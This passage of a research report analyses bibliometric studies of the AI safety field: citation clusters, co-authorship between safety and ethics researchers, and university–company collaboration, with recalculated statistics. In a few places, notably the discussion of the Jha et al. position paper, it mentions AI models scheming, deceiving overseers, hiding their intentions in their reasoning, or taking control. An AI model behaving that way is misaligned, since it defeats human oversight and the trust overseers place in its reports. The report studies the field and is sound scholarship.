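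Forum posts and preprints tended to occupy different regions on a map of the articles, but there was no sharp boundary between them. Some of the distance may also come from format. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead, and a post that opens with a story will look different from a preprint on the same problem.

The team also surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) indicates that about half of the 22 respondents seemed to use the Alignment Forum as their main outlet. This fits the count of articles but adds little to it, because the sample was small and the team had advertised the survey on the forum itself. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. One respondent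 wanted a way to find out whether someone else had already had the same idea under a different name, which suggests a drawback of working apart.

### How far did the subjects overlap?

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their count of preprints fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. Because they had extended a 2020 bibliography by hand, they suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find more. The classifier had to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other AI papers on arXiv that the alignment papers cited. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

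The classifier's AUC was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This means that, given a random alignment paper and a random cited AI paper, the classifier had a 75% chance of scoring the alignment paper as more like alignment research. In the other quarter of pairs, the ordinary AI paper scored higher, so the two literatures overlapped considerably.

But the test was harder than it would have been with a random sample of AI research. Alignment researchers had cited all 1,679 papers, so the papers were probably closer to alignment than most AI papers. Some may even have been alignment papers that the bibliographies had missed, in which case classifying them as alignment was correct but counted as an error.

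The third reason lies in the language model that produced the 768 numbers. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained it on citations, using groups of three papers: a paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that Q does not cite. Training reduces the loss

L = max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two papers' lists of numbers. The loss is zero only when the uncited paper is at least one unit farther from Q than the cited paper is. SPECTER therefore learns to place papers close to the work they cite, and Kirchner and colleagues asked their classifier to separate papers from exactly that work. A score of 0.75 under these conditions is compatible with a clearer difference between alignment and AI research as a whole.

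The 1,679 cited papers show some contact, since safety researchers were drawing on AI research outside their own literature. But the study gives no cross-citation rate, and it did not look for citations from academic papers to safety work.

The size of the safety literature also depends heavily on who draws its boundary. When Kirchner and colleagues applied the classifier to arXiv's AI section and kept every paper that scored above 75%, they added 4,621 papers, raising the number of alignment preprints from 707 to 5,328. With these included, preprints grew as fast as forum posts. Some of the added papers were no doubt ones that the bibliographies had missed, but others may have come from authors who had never thought of themselves as alignment researchers.

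### Academic work on the same problems

Academics had their own large literatures on problems that safety researchers cared about. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases for papers up to 2019 on topics such as interpretability, robustness, fairness and value alignment. The journals with the most technical papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, which were very different from the concerns of the Alignment Forum. Interpretability contributed most to the growth in the literature, while reward hacking (when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted) and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) were studied much less. Juric and colleagues also noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety research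 never appeared in peer-reviewed outlets, and thought this made researchers more likely to reinvent existing work.

Citations give a better picture of which researchers were building on one another's work. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, February 2022) used the Map of Science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. To build the map's clusters, CSET linked tens of millions of articles through 1.4 billion citations, then used an algorithm to group articles with unusually dense links to one another into about 127,000 clusters (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021, *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*).

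Toner and Acharya searched the map for work on interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research tries to stop systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system infers what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a relevant keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then judged a random sample of papers from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant.

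Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers: 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. They made up about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters. The largest of the eight, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples (deliberately misleading inputs). The United States published the most papers in all three areas. The European Union came second in interpretability and reward learning, and Chinese work on robustness grew quickly between 2018 and 2020. Toner and Acharya broke the papers down only by country or region, so their figures don't show how many came from universities, companies or safety organisations.

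This analysis includes almost no research on natural language processing (NLP). One of the 13 shortlisted clusters contained 548 papers, mostly on NLP, including some on how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya found it hard to decide which of these counted as interpretability, estimated that 16% did, and left the cluster out.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn worries about advanced AI into practical research problems, was in a ninth cluster, found by accident, rather than in any of the eight technical ones. This cluster had 1,268 papers, fewer than half of them about AI in the technical sense, and included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. AI researchers wrote *Concrete Problems* for other AI researchers, but its citation links tied it most closely to philosophy and futurism.

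This is the best evidence in these studies that the communities were separate in their citations, but it is not strong. The clusters are small, and papers routinely cite work outside their own cluster. When Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their method on review articles, which usually cover a single topic, on average only 24% of an article's references were in the same cluster as the article. So *Concrete Problems* could have had many readers in robustness and reward learning and still have been placed in a different cluster from the work in those fields.

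The links between clusters would say more. To draw the map, Rahkovsky and colleagues calculated

strength(A, B) = citations between A and B / all citations between A and other clusters

This would approximate a cross-citation rate between the ninth cluster and the eight technical ones, although it does not account for the direction of citations. Toner and Acharya described the clusters one at a time and did not publish these values.

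### Were the reinforcement learning professors part of the safety community?

The names in the "agent alignment" cluster look like evidence of an early merger. Its four most frequent authors, Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, were all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Kirchner and colleagues show that Levine was also one of only six people with more than 60 articles in the whole collection. The other five, including Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano, were well known in the safety community.

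Reinforcement learning and alignment research were connected before the Alignment Forum existed. Two of the three most-cited works in Toner and Acharya's reward learning clusters are early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what goal could explain the behaviour it observes. Andrew Ng and Russell wrote one in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng wrote the other in 2004. Russell later became one of the best-known academics in AI safety. At Berkeley, at least, the two fields had a problem and a senior researcher in common long before work on language models brought other researchers together.

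But Levine's 55 papers in the cluster do not show that Levine identified with the safety community, because nobody asked the authors what they thought they were working on. Kirchner and colleagues took their preprints from three bibliographies and a newsletter on alignment, and added others they found themselves. Each paper was included because someone interested in alignment thought it relevant. The algorithm then grouped the papers by their text, and the researchers named the cluster "agent alignment" afterwards.

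In their CSET study, Toner and Acharya found reward learning a more awkward fit with "AI safety" than robustness or interpretability. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it out of worry about giving AI systems the wrong goals, but much of the work in the clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. Their estimates of relevance were also less certain for reward learning, and for one cluster of 1,352 papers their report gives both 81% and 56%.

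The cluster is therefore good evidence that alignment researchers and RL academics shared a subject, but not that they formed one community. Co-author lists could help settle this. If Levine often wrote with people like Armstrong, who contributed 22 articles to the same cluster, that would be an early link between the two groups. If Levine wrote mostly with other RL researchers, the cluster's label would cover people who had little to do with one another. Kirchner and colleagues counted each person's articles but did not report who wrote with whom.

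"Tool alignment" is more mixed. Its five most frequent authors included Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and Christiano and Evan Hubinger from the safety community. None of the five wrote more than 20 of its 593 articles. Both communities may already have been doing research on language models by early 2022, but this list has the same limitation.

### The nearest thing to a co-authorship study

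The database that Riedel and Deibel compiled in 2020, which Kirchner and colleagues used as their starting point, contains the closest thing to a measure of joint authorship. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It aimed to cover all of the roughly 360 formal papers that 17 safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016. For each organisation, Riedel and Deibel calculated the share of its papers that it had produced with each of the other 16.

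This measures collaboration within the safety community. If one of the 17 organisations wrote a paper with an NLP group at a university outside the list, the paper counted as non-collaborative. Some of the 17 were university centres, including Russell's at Berkeley, so joint papers between a university and a company do appear, but both partners already belonged to organisations with a stated interest in safety.

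The database also offers weak evidence that safety research was spreading before 2022. The 17 organisations produced 73 of the 92 technical safety papers it lists from 2019 and 50 of the 82 from 2020, so the share from elsewhere rose from 21% to 39%. Riedel and Deibel warned against strong conclusions, because they could not explain the fall in the organisations' output and had probably missed recent papers. They also had not tried to find every paper from elsewhere, so the real share could have been higher in both years.

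It was hard to say which researchers belonged to which community, as an exchange in the comments under their post shows. Steinhardt pointed out that the database included one paper by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, but left out another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference was that the included paper had co-authors from DeepMind. Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations because they answered emails, and that Hendrycks's papers were borderline anyway. The database's rule was to exclude work that would probably have appeared even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

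Steinhardt objected that this rule could exclude work because it had succeeded. Academics had written early papers on verification (proving that a neural network will behave within set limits), many others had followed, and the work was now too mainstream to count. Steinhardt expected that the database would have included papers on verification if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published them and academics had ignored them. Riedel answered that those hypothetical papers should not have qualified either. That makes the rule consistent, but it also removes from the safety literature some of the work in which the two communities were closest.

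## Do safety and ethics researchers write papers together?

The best-known co-authorship study of AI safety researchers is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, which appeared in December 2025. It measures how often safety researchers write papers with researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies the harm AI systems already do, such as discrimination in hiring and policing. Roytburg and Miller found that about five in six collaborations stay within one of the two groups. This doesn't show how separate safety is from academic machine learning, because they count much of academic machine learning as safety research. They also pool data from 2020 to 2025, so their network measures can't show a change after 2022.

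Safety and ethics researchers often disagree in public, and Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers object that worrying about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Their critics answer that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller don't take a side, but they suspect these disagreements help keep the groups apart.

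### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences: four general AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five NLP venues, and three that specialise in ethics or safety (AIES, FAccT and the much smaller SaTML). They left out preprints, partly because nobody had reviewed them and partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML are also missing because the databases did not yet include them.

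To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper by whether safety or ethics was the main subject of its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of 120 classifications and agreed closely with each other and with the model.

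Roytburg and Miller labelled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety" (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics" (2,959), and the other 609 "mixed". They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

The safety and ethics labels come from keywords, although the language model had also sorted the papers into these two groups. A single word can change a paper's label. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, and "transparency" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list, so a fairness paper that mentions testing in its abstract can be labeled as mixed even if it has nothing to do with AI safety.

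For the author network, Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, which is 22% of the total. Of these, 2,328 (51%) are mixed, compared with 9% of authors with only one paper. Some of this difference must be keyword noise, since each additional paper is another chance to match a word from the other list. But the 51% share also suggests that many established researchers have worked on both subjects, which is hard to see from the headline figures.

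### Where did the mixed authors go?

Overall homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay within a group, was 83.1%. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors. The equivalent share for ethics was 68.2%.

These three percentages leave no room for a third group. If 73.5% of the links involving safety authors stay within safety and 26.5% cross to ethics, there are 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 safety–safety links for every crossing. The same division for ethics gives 68.2/31.8 = 2.14. Overall homophily should then be

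(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is exactly the published figure. Roytburg and Miller repeated the measurement after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors, and built a second network in which papers are linked if they share an author. The percentages fit together in the same way in all ten cases, apart from rounding. So every link they counted must have joined authors, or papers, that they treated as either safety or ethics.

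They can't have left the mixed authors out, because under their labelling rule a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100%. A paper that matches a safety keyword can't have a pure ethics author, and a paper that matches an ethics keyword can't have a pure safety author. Every paper in the corpus matches at least one of these keywords, so no pure safety author can have written one with a pure ethics author.

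The published 83.1% therefore implies that the network included mixed authors and that each was counted on one side, presumably the side with more of their keyword matches. Neither version of the paper explains this step, but the published version of *Mind the Gap* links to the code and data, so it should be possible to check. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right if half of the authors matched keywords from both lists.

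### How much of the separation is real?

Based on the link counts, safety authors hold 55.3% of the link-ends and ethics authors 44.7%, so random mixing would put 51% of links within groups (0.553² + 0.447²). The right-hand column of this table was calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| Links counted | Observed share within the group | Share expected from random mixing |
|---|---|---|
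| All links between authors | 83.1% | 51% |
| Links with at least one safety author | 73.5% | 38% |
| Links with at least one ethics author | 68.2% | 29% |
| All links between papers | 71.2% | 52% |
| Links with at least one safety paper | 46.5% | 25% |
| Links with at least one ethics paper | 61.6% | 43% |

(The expected figure for safety authors is 38% rather than 55% because a link between two safety authors counts once but uses two of their link-ends.)

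Assortativity, which is homophily corrected for chance, is (0.831 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506) = 0.66 in the author network. This is also this report's own calculation, since Roytburg and Miller report only the uncorrected figures. Links between safety and ethics authors were therefore about a third as common as they would be under random mixing. The value is slightly higher than Newman's figure for assortativity by race among San Francisco couples.

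But 0.66 probably overstates the separation, because co-authors get part of their labels from the paper they wrote together. A simple example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that everyone writes two papers, that each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and that co-authors come together at random. Take someone who has co-written a safety paper. There is a one-half chance that their other paper is also about safety, which makes them a safety author. Otherwise they have one of each, and a coin toss decides. They end up as a safety author with probability 3/4, and so does their co-author. The two will have the same label with probability

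(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

even though nobody in the example prefers like-minded colleagues. Measured against 62.5% instead of 51%, the published homophily would give an assortativity of 0.55. The real correction depends on how many papers each author wrote, so this shows the direction of the error and only roughly its size. The study's significance tests do not remove it. Shuffling the labels breaks the connection between an author's label and their papers, so the shuffled networks lack a source of similarity that the real one has.

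The same example shows how the two groups could be separate even if nobody were reluctant to work together. If authors stay with the same subject for about 81% of their other papers, and choose co-authors at random from everyone working on that subject, homophily would be 83%. The groups would be largely separate because most people specialise and write papers with others who work on the same subject.

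The paper network avoids the problem of shared labels, since each paper's label comes only from its own text. Its assortativity is 0.40, so the separation is weaker there but still clear. However, two papers are linked when the same person worked on both, so this figure measures how far individuals keep to one subject. Prolific authors dominate it, because someone with 20 papers creates 190 links.

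Roytburg and Miller conclude from this network that a small number of bridge authors hold the two literatures together. When they removed the 400 best-connected nodes, homophily among authors rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Assortativity, again calculated for this report, rose from 0.66 to about 0.81. Well-connected authors therefore account for many of the links between the two literatures. Some of this would be true of any two subjects, because people with long publication records have had more opportunities to work on both.

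They also found that the safety figure in the paper network rose from 46.5% to 62.0%, and inferred that the diversity of safety research is concentrated in a few "hub" papers. But about 12 of those 15.5 percentage points come from the change in group sizes. The removals left safety papers with 54% of the link-ends instead of 39%, which raises the share expected from random mixing from 25% to 37%.

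### Are the connections unusually fragile?

*Mind the Gap* reports that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and that the top 5% lie on 88.1%. The abstract attributes the second result to 5% of papers, but the figures in the body are for authors.

These percentages are only slightly higher than those in random networks with shuffled labels, where the top 1% carry 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% carry 86.4%. The division between safety and ethics therefore adds about five percentage points to the first figure and less than two to the second. The gap is larger against networks with rewired links, where the top 1% carry 38.3%, but that comparison mainly shows that real co-authorship networks differ from random ones.

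Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile. After they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to 0.0%. They take this as a sign that exchange between the fields depends on a few people. But the share also fell to 0.0% in both kinds of random network, probably because the top 1% was a fixed list and removing 100 authors removed everyone on it.

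The top 5% give a more useful comparison. After 200 removals, their share of the paths had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. *Mind the Gap* describes the real decline as much faster than in the random networks, but by these numbers it was slightly slower than with shuffled labels and far slower than with rewired links. When the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) published the paper in July 2026, the abstract no longer included the claim that removing a few authors or papers greatly increases segregation, though the argument about fragility remains in the article.

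The divide also looks smaller when measured by the distance between authors than by homophily. The table shows the share of author pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Maximum steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a randomly chosen safety author than another ethics author. Ethics researchers are thinly connected to each other, and safety researchers are more tightly connected. Roytburg and Miller compare the chance of reaching someone in the other group with the average of the two groups' chances of reaching their own members. They find a gap of 2.4 points at five steps (p < 0.01) and 1.0 point at seven, which is not statistically significant. They also report that paths between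 safety and ethics authors are longer when weighted by how often people have worked together, although the average distances are similar.

The paper's strongest result of this kind is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But 21.5% seems too high for chance. If shuffling only reassigns labels among the same safety and ethics authors, a safety–ethics pair is as likely to connect as any other pair, so the expected figure is the average over all pairs. With 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, this report calculates that average as 18.6%. It would reach 21.5% only if safety authors made up 83% of the two groups combined.

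The most likely explanation is that the shuffling also gave safety and ethics labels to the mixed authors, who have longer publication records and probably more co-authors. If so, part of the shortfall exists because pure authors have fewer connections in general. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6. And if the real pairs included only pure authors, some extra distance was inevitable because, for the reason given above, no safety author could be one step from an ethics author.

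### NLP research on both sides of the line

Even with these corrections, the study would not test whether the safety community merged with academic machine learning. Its safety keywords include "interpretability", "explainability", "human feedback", "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution", which are all common in academic work. One example of a safety paper in the instructions to the language model is a paper that presents a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Many NLP groups do such work without seeing themselves as part of the AI safety field.

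If a researcher at Redwood Research and an NLP professor wrote a paper about jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), their collaboration would be evidence of a merger, but Roytburg and Miller's method would normally count it as collaboration within safety. The reported homophily could therefore have stayed the same or risen even if the whole safety community had begun to write with NLP professors in 2023.

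The ethics side also includes a lot of academic NLP work, where the keywords include "hate speech", "content moderation" and "debiasing". A third of the corpus (2,156 papers) comes from the NLP venues. Another fifth comes from AIES and FAccT, where the filters kept more than 90% of papers. Only 112 papers come from SaTML. Some of the measured separation may therefore be between NLP researchers who work on different topics, or between people who attend FAccT and people who attend the large technical conferences.

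Probably few of these "safety" authors belong to the safety community. In the count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which defined safety somewhat differently, only about 16% of the safety papers from 2026 had visible ties to safety organisations and funders. The corpus also does not include the Alignment Forum.

The other difficulty is that the network combines papers from different years. A chart in the published version of *Mind the Gap* shows the number of papers growing from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, with 1,275 in the incomplete year 2025. Two thirds of the corpus dates from 2023 or later, so the pooled network mostly describes the period after ChatGPT. Roytburg and Miller report no homophily, bridge or distance figures for single years. The data are now public, so someone could calculate yearly figures, and could also relabel the authors by employer or earlier publications to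 separate the safety community from academics who study similar problems.

### Do separate authors have conflicting aims?

Roytburg and Miller want the two groups to work together. They propose shared benchmarks, such as a test of whether a model both resists jailbreaking and treats social groups fairly. They also propose conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, since the two literatures share many themes.

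Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that such proposals are premature, because a study of who writes with whom cannot show whether the groups' aims are compatible. They distinguish three aims that people call "AI alignment". The first is task reliability, or getting a system to do what its developers and users want. The second is to prevent AI from making society worse, for example by spreading misinformation or entrenching inequality. The third is to prevent advanced AI from taking control away from people.

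Progress towards one of these aims can set back another. Someone worried about misinformation will want language models to invent fewer false statements, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that the same work makes models more capable and more aware of their situation. That could help a model with bad aims deceive its overseers. Task reliability raises a similar conflict, because a model trained to write reasoning that looks acceptable may perform well by its developers' standards while learning to hide what it intends to do.

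Jha and colleagues are right that insular authorship is not evidence of conflicting aims. Since it is not evidence of compatible aims either, the network results can't support the view that the barriers are mainly social. The case for conflict also lacks measurements. Jha and colleagues list as an open question how often reducing false statements increases the abilities a scheming model would need. They accept that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, could serve several aims at once. Their examples make it plausible that the aims sometimes conflict but don't show how often.

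Jha and colleagues also draw nearly the opposite practical lesson from the same study. They argue that conferences should have separate groups of reviewers for the different kinds of alignment work, because researchers cluster and each cluster probably has its own expertise. The data do not justify relying on the clusters this much. Jha and colleagues treat the safety authors as people concerned with AI takeover, but the study's keywords also cover robustness and human feedback, much of which would fall under task reliability in their own scheme. They also call the finding "citation homophily", although Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and deliberately left citations out.

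Jha and colleagues report that the phrase "AI alignment" gained more and more meanings as academic and industry researchers took it up after 2016. An NLP professor and a safety researcher can therefore write a paper about "alignment" together even if the professor wants a more useful assistant and the safety researcher wants to prevent an AI takeover. Their co-authorship would not mean that they had adopted each other's aims.

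### Shared problems, little discussion

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, March 2026) compares what the two fields write about, using about 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are all those from AIES and FAccT from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no comparable conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 papers from their own earlier review and added about 1,400 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers.

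The list of organisations includes Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Meta, Google Research and the Canadian institute Mila. Jha and colleagues excluded papers that they judged not to be about safety, yet the remaining papers still include a good deal of ordinary machine learning. One paper they cite as an example from the safety side is about training image models without labelled data. David Krueger wrote it with several others, including Yann LeCun, who, as they note, has called fears of an AI takeover "ridiculously overblown". The paper is a real collaboration between a safety researcher and a prominent sceptic, but its subject has little to do with their disagreement.

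One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and up to three ways of reducing risk. The two fields shared concerns about systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of where training data came from, and malicious use. They often approach these problems differently. Ethics researchers want explanations that help someone challenge an automated decision, while safety researchers more often want to understand and control the internal workings of a model.

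Other problems appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Only ethics papers gave much attention to algorithmic management at work, unequal environmental effects or the collection of data without consent. Only safety papers dealt with systems that improve themselves, collusion between AI agents, or models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reach their answers. Since nobody repeated the annotation independently, the exact counts for each topic are less reliable than the broad pattern.

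In a later revision, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked whether the papers discuss the other field at all. A language model scored 3,555 papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engage with the other field's positions, and again on how far they bring the two fields' concerns together. Of these papers, 95.4% scored low on both. Among the other 163 papers, 72 only brought the concerns together, 32 only engaged with the other field's positions, and 59 did both.

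An ethics paper about RLHF received the lowest engagement score unless it discussed safety researchers' positions or the relationship between the fields, and a passing citation was not enough to raise a paper out of the low range. The 95.4% can therefore include papers that cite the other field's work. People checked 272 papers and agreed reasonably well with the model's scores (Cohen's kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The rare groups contain so few papers that even occasional mistakes could change their sizes noticeably.

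Even the papers that scored low on both often dealt with the other field's problems. Among them, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the list drawn up for safety, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list. This is consistent with the fields coming to share topics without much discussion between them. Their titles and abstracts also grew more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike. The trend could also reflect a change in the share of safety papers that came from large laboratories.

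Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded 1,254 positions on specific risks and remedies in the 163 papers that do address the other field. Of these positions, 71% were supportive, 26% were supportive with conditions or otherwise mixed, and only 1.4% were rejections. This is some evidence against a general conflict of aims, although papers that discuss the other field may be unusually favourable to it. The conditions also include conflicts of the kind that Jha and colleagues have in mind. For example, one paper reports that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups, and another proves that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

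Most of the discussion between the fields was about values and governance. Papers that addressed the other field were less likely than the rest to work on technical subjects such as interpretability, robustness and uncertainty estimation. They also mentioned discrimination as a danger more often than they offered methods for reducing it. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, but most were in the same direction. The safety–ethics comparison provides little evidence about the technical subjects, where the safety community and academic machine learning are most likely to overlap.

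## Do university and company researchers write safety papers together?

University and company researchers do write AI safety papers together, but nobody has shown that they do so more often than before 2022. The main co-authorship network that covers both groups contains only 200 hand-picked papers and combines eleven years, so it doesn't show change over time. Across AI research as a whole, about a quarter of preprints have authors from both universities and companies, and the share was nearly the same in 2025 as in 2021.

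The number of papers that universities and companies write together is only weak evidence for or against a merger, because where researchers work is a poor guide to which community they belong to. For example, a paper by Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Anthropic would be a collaboration between a university and a company, but both groups are part of the AI safety community.

### Who writes safety papers?

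The broadest count comes from the *Research Almanac*, which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) last updated in August 2026. It covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. According to its AI safety page, 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, had an author at an American organisation. That implies about 56,000 safety articles in all.

The page doesn't give safety's share of AI research, but a rough estimate is nearly 3%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total of about 2 million AI articles. ETO's earlier estimates of safety's share were about 2%, for 2017–2022 in *The state of global AI safety research* and for 2018–2023 in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

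Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities or public institutes. The table shows the top seven and Microsoft, which came tenth.

| Organisation | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles among the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
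| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 |

The ten most productive companies have 1,787 articles between them, about 3% of the total. This counts an article twice if two of them wrote it together, but ETO doesn't know every author's employer, so the true share is probably higher.

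ETO counts research on making AI safe in almost any sense, and the safety community wrote only a small part of it. Prominent clusters in ETO's data include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a system learns from). Robert Bosch, a car-parts maker, ranks eighth among companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten.

The three editions also can't be used as a time series. Google fell from first to seventh among producers of safety articles between the 2018–2023 and 2019–2024 editions, although the two periods share five years. ETO had improved its data on authors' employers in the meantime, which probably explains more of the drop than any change in Google's publishing.

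### Why a few company papers collect so many citations

Google's safety articles average more than twice as many citations as Carnegie Mellon's, mostly because of a small number of highly cited Google articles. Google's 119 most-cited safety articles, a third of its total, average 540 citations each and account for about 89% of its safety citations. Carnegie Mellon's citations are also concentrated, but its 126 most-cited articles average 366.

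*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap for the companies that build the best-known models. The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. The study classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

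The study divides each paper among its authors so that several institutions don't each get full credit for it. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half of the paper and half of its citations. Counted this way, across all generative AI research, the universities wrote 3,578 papers and received 78,858 citations, while the companies wrote 1,527 papers and received 119,845 citations. OpenAI's 64 papers received slightly more citations than Carnegie Mellon's 878 papers.

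Such totals can change greatly when a single paper is missing. Strauss and colleagues found that their data omitted OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, as many as 433 University of Washington papers combined. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%.

The totals also don't show who did the citing. Thousands of university papers may cite OpenAI because they use its methods, which would be evidence that academics borrow from companies. But calculating a rate of cross-citation would require sorting the citing papers by employer, which the study didn't do. The company work also doesn't all come from safety teams, since the study treats Google and Google DeepMind as one institution.

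Strauss and colleagues remark in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between university and company researchers. They give no number, and readers can't calculate one from their tables. The 795 university papers and 383 company papers add up to exactly 1,178, so they must have assigned each joint paper to one side or counted it twice.

Counts by Strauss and colleagues give a little indirect evidence. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors, the university total fell from 795 to 438 and the company total from 383 to 255. If every author contributed equally, people at other institutions did about 45% of the work on the university papers and a third of the work on the company papers. The companies seem to have worked more on their own, but many of the universities' outside partners were probably at other universities.

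The two sectors also worked on different subjects. Company research was mostly about alignment and testing models before release, and by the end of the period only the universities did much work on ethics and bias. This difference would reduce joint papers even if researchers in both sectors were willing to collaborate. Strauss and colleagues add that researchers constantly move between universities and companies, so the sectors may be exchanging people while writing few papers together.

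### A network of 200 well-known papers

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026) examines co-authorship directly. Anna Thieser and another social science PhD student at Columbia University published it on LessWrong and asked readers to help check the data. They planned to revise the networks after a month of comments, so the results are provisional.

The students wanted to collect the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers and added others by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the social network X and the publications of prominent researchers. They then compared their collection with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the recommended reading of Russell's centre at Berkeley. The final collection contained 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

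University and company researchers form distinct clusters in the co-authorship network, but more than 95% of all authors are linked to one another through chains of co-authors. In a similar network of institutions, 95.6% are linked in this way. Universities are the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each contributed more papers than any university but rank much lower in centrality, which the students take as a sign of insularity.

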